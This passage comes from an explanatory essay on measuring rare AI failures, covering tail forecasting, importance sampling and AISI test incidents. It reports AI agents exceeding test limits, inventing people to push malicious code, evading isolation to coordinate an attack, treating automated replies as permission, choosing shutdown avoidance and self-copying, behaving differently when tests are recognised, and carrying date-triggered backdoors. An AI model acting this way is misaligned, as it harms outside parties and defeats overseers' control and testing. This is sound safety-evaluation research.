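The labels should also be treated with caution. Six reviewers checked them on 80 conversations and accepted the list of the assistant's values in 98.8 percent of cases. However, accepting a list they had been shown is easier than producing the same list independently, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another. The labels for Claude's conversations also came from a Claude model, which may be biased towards finding helpfulness, much as people may be biased towards seeing themselves as outgoing.

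Each conversation happened only once, so the study can only partly separate context from sampling variation. Chance largely averages out over thousands of conversations about relationships, so the differences between kinds of task reflect context. But when two conversations about similar relationship problems differ, we can't tell whether the users' words or the model's sampling caused the difference. Replaying some of the conversations several times would answer this, but the privacy rules would make that harder because the researchers could see only totals for groups of conversations.

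Those rules also affect the rare end of the distribution. The software discarded any feature that appeared in only one conversation or a few, so the published figures would omit a kind of bad behaviour that occurred only once that week. Huang and colleagues still found undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01 percent of conversations, or roughly 30 in the sample. These values led them to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

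### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Rerunning the same task many times, which Huang and colleagues couldn't do, is the basis of a study of how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong in the same way each time or in a different way on each run. They divided a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

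With squared errors, the measure gives models A and B nearly opposite scores. In every context, A's average failure rate is 0.001 and the target is 0, so its squared bias is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.000999. Its error-incoherence is therefore 99.9 percent. B fails only in its bad contexts, where it fails every time, so its error-incoherence is 0.

This holds only if the researcher does the calculation separately for each context. If the researcher first pools runs from many randomly chosen contexts, B's failures look like rare, unpredictable events and its error-incoherence is also 99.9 percent. Whether a model counts as inconsistent therefore depends on what the researcher keeps fixed between runs.

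Hägele and colleagues varied the prompt in some experiments but not in others. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, running each task at least 30 times. For coding tasks and questions about the model's own safety, they repeated the same task. But for two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on general knowledge, they put ten different sets of example questions before each question and ran each version three times. In these multiple-choice tests, a model that was always right after five of the example sets and always wrong after the other five would count as inconsistent, although anyone who knew which examples it had been given could predict whether it would be right.

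Another experiment used small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models always picked the most likely token, so they had no sampling variation. All their variance came from different starting points, which are differences in context.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task, split at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

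*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests another possible explanation, which is that on many questions a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent, but a user could still treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that another run might give a different answer.

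Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size while bias stayed the same, so the remaining error was more systematic. Averaging therefore helps when a model's errors vary between samples, but not when it repeats the same error. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo.

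The evidence about model size is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. In the small models that imitated a program, bias fell faster with size than variance did. The study also includes an earlier survey in which 11 people ranked 60 entities, such as animals, organisations and AI models, by either intelligence or coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

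*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post criticising these results, argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the study's abstract emphasised the exceptions. One of the researchers replied in the comments that two of the three main comparisons show a clear link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. Those two comparisons, the survey and the small imitation models, did not measure the errors of a language model that anyone uses. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent and the finding about length their most robust.

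The critic also objects to the word "incoherence", because the score doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, but it would count as almost perfectly "incoherent". A broken model would count as perfectly "coherent" if it always gave the same answer. One of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the current version uses "error-incoherence". Another post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, objects that even the narrower measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

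The most important disagreement is about safety. Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The critic replies that they assume models won't deceive people to pursue hidden goals. One of the researchers says a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

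Model B shows when that answer holds. If a deceptive model misbehaves only in rare contexts, the misbehaviour will show up as bias only when the test includes those contexts and the researchers analyse them separately. If they pool contexts, it will look like inconsistency, and if the test leaves those contexts out, there will be no error to classify as either. Thirty runs per task are also too few to reveal rare failures that come from sampling. A model with A's failure rate would have only about a 3 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 runs. The study is therefore good evidence about the tested models' ordinary mistakes, but weak evidence about rare and deliberate ones.

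### Which contexts to count

A model's failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of contexts it is used in. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished its work in one of every 10,000 chats and one of every 100 long coding jobs. If coding jobs make up 1 percent of its use, its overall failure rate is about 0.0002. If they make up 20 percent, the rate is about 0.0021, about ten times as high, though the model hasn't changed.

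Psychologists rarely have to choose these weights. Anna lives through one sequence of hours, and how she spends her month determines how much parties and seminars count towards her distribution. A model has no such single sequence, so its developer has to choose the weights. The developer could weight contexts by how often they occurred last week, give every kind of task equal weight, or consider only the worst context anyone has found. For B, the first method would give a failure rate of 0.001 if last week was typical, and the last would give 1.

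Last week's conversations seem the closest equivalent to Anna's month, and they suit a developer who wants to know what an ordinary user will experience. But they reflect the particular users who were sampled. Huang and colleagues, for example, sampled the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's own chat service, so their figures don't cover how the model behaves in other companies' software.

Users also choose contexts in response to what the model does. If someone publishes one of B's bad contexts and 1 percent of all conversations come to include it, B's failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, whereas no such discovery could raise A's. A failure rate measured from past conversations can therefore be far too low for a model like B, especially when some users want it to fail.

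The model also affects its contexts, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. A careless answer early in a conversation can anger the user, which can change how the model answers later. A researcher can deal with this by treating only the starting point as the context and everything that follows as a single response. The sampling term then includes the later effects of early chance choices, as well as any variation in what users and tools send back.

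Fleeson's students were the same people in both weeks, but developers replace models. Huang and colleagues' main sample ended on 25 February 2025, and by 27 February they were collecting conversations with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two samples gave very similar results, but Claude 3 Opus, from the same family, expressed noticeably different values. Researchers therefore have to measure each time whether two versions behave similarly. If a developer changes only the standing instructions, the model stays the same and its contexts change, but users may notice just as large a difference.

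Many copies of a model can also run at once. If 1,000 copies of A start in the same context, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one fails, but more than a handful of failures is very unlikely. With 1,000 copies of B, usually none fail, but one time in 1,000 they all do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A company that relies on copies to check each other's work would be much safer with A, because the copies of B make the same mistake together. Copies that exchange messages also add to each other's contexts, so a researcher can't treat their runs as independent.

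These objections are strongest against a single failure rate. The probability that a particular version of a model fails in a fixed context doesn't depend on who uses it or how often that context occurs. Combining many such probabilities into one number is the only step that requires weights. A developer could therefore publish separate failure rates for chats and coding jobs, and a company could weight them by its own use when combining them. The result would be reliable only if the company's coding jobs resembled the ones in the test. Even then, a low overall rate for coding jobs could hide an instruction that makes the model fail every time.

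## Estimating rare behaviour in the tail

If an instruction makes a model fail every time but hardly anybody gives it, those failures are in the tail of the model's behaviour. We can learn little about tails from the mean and standard deviation, whether the distribution comes from a model or a person.

Suppose Nora's agreeableness states average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and we want to know how often she drops to 2 or lower, which would mean open hostility. A score of 2 is 3.5 standard deviations below her average, and how often she scores that low depends on the shape of her distribution. It could be normal, or it could be Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also symmetrical and single-peaked but has tails that thin out much more slowly. The table compares the two, with the t distribution rescaled to the same mean and standard deviation. It treats the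 scale as unbounded, although real ratings stop at 1 and 7.

| | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Within one point of the mean | 68% | 82% |
| At 3.5 or lower | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| At 2 or lower | 0.02% | 0.45% |

The two curves give nearly the same frequency for Nora being at 3.5 or lower, but the t distribution puts her at 2 or lower about 19 times as often as the other curve does. Other shapes could make scores that low even more common. If we assume nothing about the shape, we can conclude from her mean and standard deviation only that she is at 2 or lower at most 7.5 percent of the time, which is 1/(1 + 3.5²).

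A few dozen reports aren't enough to tell which of the two curves is right. The chance that 40 reports would include no state of 2 or lower is 99 percent if Nora's states are normally distributed and 83 percent if they follow the t distribution. Reports near her mean give some evidence, since about 27 of the 40 should lie within a point of it under the normal distribution and about 33 under the t distribution. But that count typically varies by about three through chance, and a distribution with a sharp peak can still have thin tails.

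### A clean record

A model that has never failed in testing may still fail in use, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound.

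Zero failures in 3,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, a tester needs three million runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the contexts that the claim covers. A model like B either always fails or never fails in a given context, so running it 30 times in each of 100 contexts gives only 100 independent results, not 3,000, and the bound is 3 percent.

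OpenAI can run unusually large tests because it has records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model before release and counts how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models, and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from real use. But even if all 1.3 million replies had come from one model and none had shown a certain behaviour, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 2,300 cases in a billion conversations.

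### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't distinguish contexts where the model nearly failed from those where it was never likely to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps.

First, they estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can run the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears, or calculate the probability of one particular response from the model's token probabilities. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 counts as riskier than one it always refuses.

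Second, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, 0.01 becomes −1.53 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The scores keep the queries in the same order but have no upper or lower limit.

Third, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher:

log(share of queries above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

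Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many draws approximately follows one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family. They support this by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

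Fourth, they extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability. This probability is their forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 percent (10⁻³), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 percent (10⁻²). A tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −3 to −2. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by two thirds again.

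| Queries | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each might well see no failures. Even so, according to the forecast, a million queries are likely to include one that fails about a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The first is the elicitation probability of the riskiest single query. The second is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent. The third is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no query is especially risky, as when 1,000 copies of model A run at once.

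### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasts on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

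In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that such a miss made little practical difference, and the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02.

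For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and estimated the tail from it, which is the same shortcut that fails for Nora. This method underestimated the riskiest query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

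The gap was wider for forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold. The straight line was typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the normal distribution by a factor of several thousand. Enlarging the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries made the normal distribution's forecasts worse, partly because the larger sets left only rarer behaviours to forecast. Estimating the mean and standard deviation more precisely also doesn't correct the error that comes from assuming the wrong shape.

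Most of these tests defined the unwanted behaviour as one particular sentence or keyword, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. A model could give the same information in other words, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts of the riskiest query were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the riskiest query in use would be no worse than the riskiest in the test. When no test query had a 50 percent chance of producing the unwanted behaviour but a later one did, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

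Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They used about 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions like those a company might give a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions. In each question, one option had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on a normal distribution. When they averaged over groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

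A third application used the forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous query when spending the same amount of money. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, mentions only the higher figure of 79 percent, which covers cases where the two models' results differed by more than a hundredfold.

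None of these extrapolations went beyond about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues chose sizes they could check, and checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the line to continue, since another thousandfold increase covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale as the last one. But as the line is extended, any error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate, and the chance of meeting a query unlike any in the test grows.

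### Making failures more common

An earlier method produces the rare failures on purpose instead of extrapolating from ordinary queries. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models with one, two or four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they measured these by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to see most of these events.

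Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Suppose a model fails when, and only when, the input contains a certain word, which happens in one input in a million. A tester puts the word into half of the test inputs. To correct for this, the tester counts each failure as 0.000002 (one in a million divided by one half) instead of 1. About half of the runs fail, so after a few dozen runs the average is close to the correct rate, 0.000001. Wu and Hilton's versions found useful changes to the input automatically, by calculating which tokens would push the model towards the target.

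Someone has to find the word for this to work, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no example of the failure. The better one recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for a sample of inputs. It split each record into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,000 records yield about 4 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was less accurate still and did barely better than giving the same answer every time.

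Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test that leaves out the date would trigger the failure, though traces of the mechanism might be visible inside the model. The evidence so far comes from tiny models and single tokens, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long responses or actions.

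Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole responses from larger models. To show why this is needed, they first put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they always took the most likely next token, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

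Sampling at that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its activations. They sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's internals, and errors by the model that judges which answers are harmful carry over into the estimates.

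Others have since tried to remove some of these requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it needs no unsafe version. The method repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, but it still requires access to the model's internal activations to identify these responses.

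*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's replies. The method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as extreme, and repeats. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach behaviour that one prompt in 1,000 would produce. With as few as 200 replies, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write replies that are far too long. However, the method uses another model to help convert random numbers into prompts, and changing that model can change the result substantially. The researchers warn that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but aren't estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

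Importance sampling and methods that approach the failure in stages produce many failures by design. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may be dangerous, even during a test, when the failures are severe. This risk is a good reason to prefer extrapolation where it works.

### When extrapolation breaks

Anthropic's summary compares the forecasts to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict the temperature further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't show it. A forecast can fail in the same way when a new kind of context appears. If one query in 100,000 is of a kind that nearly always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 1 percent chance of including one, while a million uses will include about ten. When the test includes none,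 the line is fitted only to the other queries, and it may fit them perfectly while missing these failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050 from the same collection. They picked that example because the error was large, but forecasting from a test to public release requires extrapolating much further than eightfold.

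Besides a rare kind of query, the shape of the tail can also cause errors. The method requires the tail to follow a straight line, but Schwarzer and Niekum show that the tails of normal distributions and many others don't. The forecast will be too low if the tail thins out more slowly than the line, and too high if it thins out faster. With only ten points, chance also adds error, which tends to push forecasts upwards. That may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

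A model like B has an elicitation probability of zero in every harmless context, so a test without a bad context contains no near misses to extrapolate from. Schwarzer and Niekum point out more generally that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

Their solution was to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use, then trained the model so that its behaviour on the small set gave a more accurate forecast of its behaviour on the large one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the model's worst-case risk, because the training never rewarded a riskier answer. The approach presumably helps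 only with inputs like those in the large set.

The same result shows why a forecast for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next. The shape of the tail depends on the model, and training can change it, so a developer who retrains a model has to collect new elicitation probabilities and fit a new line. Even if the new version fails less often on every query in the old test, its tail could thin out more slowly.

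Forecasts are least reliable when users are trying to make the model fail. Jones and colleagues assume that users' queries are drawn independently from the same source as the test queries, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to what the model does. If a query has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also improve the query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. One request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but its most successful rewording had a 19 percent chance.

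A developer can imitate such users by searching for failures directly. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, and can miss others if the tester looks in the wrong place. The results also don't give a failure rate, because the tester selected queries that produce failures. For a determined user, the number of attempts needed to find a query that causes a failure matters more than the failure rate over ordinary queries, and a forecast from randomly drawn queries doesn't estimate that number.

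## Turning test results into a safety claim

After counting a model's failures, a tester still has to say what the count implies for people who will use the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to do this in August 2026, after agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

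### Ten runs out of 122

Each agent was a language model that worked by itself, over many steps, to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The public can't use the models in this configuration.

The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI points out that it didn't include rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. These flaws can't be the whole explanation, since some agents broke out of the task's limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

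In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

Ten of 122 is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. The interval contains the underlying rates compatible with that count. The Wilson method, used here, includes a rate *p* if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* and *n* is 122.

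However, the runs came from two models. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
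| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled figure of 8.2 percent does not describe any of these models, and it depends on how many runs AISI gave each one. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would probably have gone wrong.

The intervals also assume that runs are independent. One reason to doubt this is that the 19 actions occurred in only ten of the 122 runs. If they had fallen at random, about 18 runs would contain at least one. Part of the difference comes from pooling the models, but scattering Mythos 5's 17 actions at random among its own 43 runs and Sol's two among its 35 would still give about 16 runs with an action. The actions therefore clustered within runs, as they would if an agent that has broken one rule tends to break several.

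AISI reports that most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Such clustering is a reason to count runs instead of actions, because someone else could divide the same effort into 12 actions or 30.

The second reason is more troublesome because it also affects the count of runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

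Statisticians allow for such links by calculating an effective sample size. If runs come in groups of *m*, and the outcomes of two runs in the same group correlate at *r*, then *n* runs contain about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If AISI's 122 runs came in groups of 12 with a correlation of .1, they would be equivalent to about 58 independent runs, and the interval for the pooled rate would widen to 3.5–18.1 percent.

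A week before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic had published a much lower rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. This rate, one run in 47,000, is nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. But Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access and got it only through a misconfiguration. Most of the runs presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone outside the test, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

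A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports another AISI result from the same summer, in which Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs. AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating, whether or not it affected anyone outside the test. Sol's 12.6 percent and 2.9 percent rates therefore measure different behaviours, and neither is a correction of the other.

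### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI then built a simulated test of the worst behaviour it had seen in July, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 100 invented hacking exercises, again with the cyber classifiers off, and ran each exercise five times. Other language models simulated all the network's responses, so the agents never touched a real system.

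OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The even older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer exercises.

The difference between Astra and Sol is 22.9 percentage points. If all 500 runs of each model were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would be 18.4 to 27.4 points. But the five runs of each exercise are unlikely to be independent. If they always ended the same way, each model would have only 100 separate results, and the interval would be wider, from 12.8 to 33.0 points, but still far from zero.

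In early testing, AISI had identified ten of the exercises as the ones where Astra went out of bounds most often, so these need a separate check. In a later comparison, Astra attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs of these ten. If those runs are part of the main result, Astra's rate in the other 90 exercises was about 27 percent, so the ten don't account for Astra's higher overall rate than Sol's.

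The comparison therefore supports the claim that, in exercises of this kind with the classifiers off, Astra attempts such attacks several times as often as Sol. AISI repeated the test a month later with eight models and got similar figures, 32 percent for Astra and 7 percent for Sol.

We can't use the 29 percent rate from the test to calculate how often Astra attacks somebody in ordinary sessions. Souly and colleagues had a model write exercises that were likely to draw out the behaviour. Nearly all began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, and in each one internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. These conditions rarely occur when people ask a model for help with everyday tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

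Small changes to the exercises also had large effects. AISI added one line to the instructions for the ten worst exercises, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a reduction by a factor of about six, which is larger than the difference between Astra and Sol.

No human was there to answer the agents' questions, which may have raised Astra's rate. In the same ten exercises, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. Sol never asked for permission, so a human supervisor would have had fewer chances to stop it.

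OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both results could be right if the models, like Mischel's two men, behave badly in different contexts.

Which model fails less often overall can depend on the context distribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose Astra fails in 29.2 percent of hacking exercises like AISI's and 0.1 percent of all other tasks, while Sol fails in 6.3 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively. Astra has the lower overall failure rate as long as fewer than about one task in 230 is such an exercise. A company should therefore prefer Sol for testing its network security and Astra for office work.

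GPT-5.5's record of no attacks also needs careful interpretation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined why models stopped short of an attack. Sol and Astra mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside their task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account. A low attack rate that depends on such obstacles may rise as models become more capable, even if they become no more willing to attack.

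Capability is already changing between versions of the same model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a later AISI test in which both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. The newer version typically took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the older one. The 29.2 percent figure applies only to GPT-6 Astra. Some Astra runs in the supply-chain test ended only because the agent ran out of its allotted turns, so a faster version might get further in the same exercises.

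### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In AISI's July test, a few agents used what others had left behind. Agents at OpenAI cooperated on a far larger scale earlier that month, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied these agents' messages and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

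Of the 1,200 agents that had found the shared message board, 700 took part in the attack, or 58 percent. The chance that any given agent will attack a company is a different figure, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 30,000, about 2.3 percent took part. We could also count the whole run as one large experiment that ended in an attack, which gives a failure rate of one in one.

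None of these figures would give a useful forecast, because the agents did not decide separately. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided independently, with a 58 percent chance of joining, the number of attackers would typically vary by only about 17 between repetitions. But one agent started the message board, another found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using it. Without those two agents, the number of attackers might have been close to zero.

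Even a weak correlation between agents' behaviour greatly reduces the information we get from testing many of them. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,200 agents whose behaviour correlates at .05 provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Testing agents one at a time does not reveal this kind of failure. Copies of the invented Model A rarely fail together when they work alone, but if they can exchange messages, one failure may set off hundreds. A company that plans to run 1,000 copies needs results from tests that ran many copies at once, with the same means of communication they will have when deployed.

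The investigators warn that their counts are approximate, because their data omit a small part of the activity and they had to rely on unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The 700 attackers weren't all copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the same investigation, estimates that Sol produced about 5 percent of the activity and that an internal OpenAI model produced most of the rest. The incident is good evidence that dependence between agents can be very strong, but we can infer little from it about how often any released model would behave this way.

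### When a model recognises a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it might attack more readily because nobody would get hurt, and the test would overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it might hold back, and the test would understate the danger.

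Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both kinds of recognition in the models' written reasoning. Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol and less than 10 percent for the other models. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may therefore reflect how often each model recognised the simulation.

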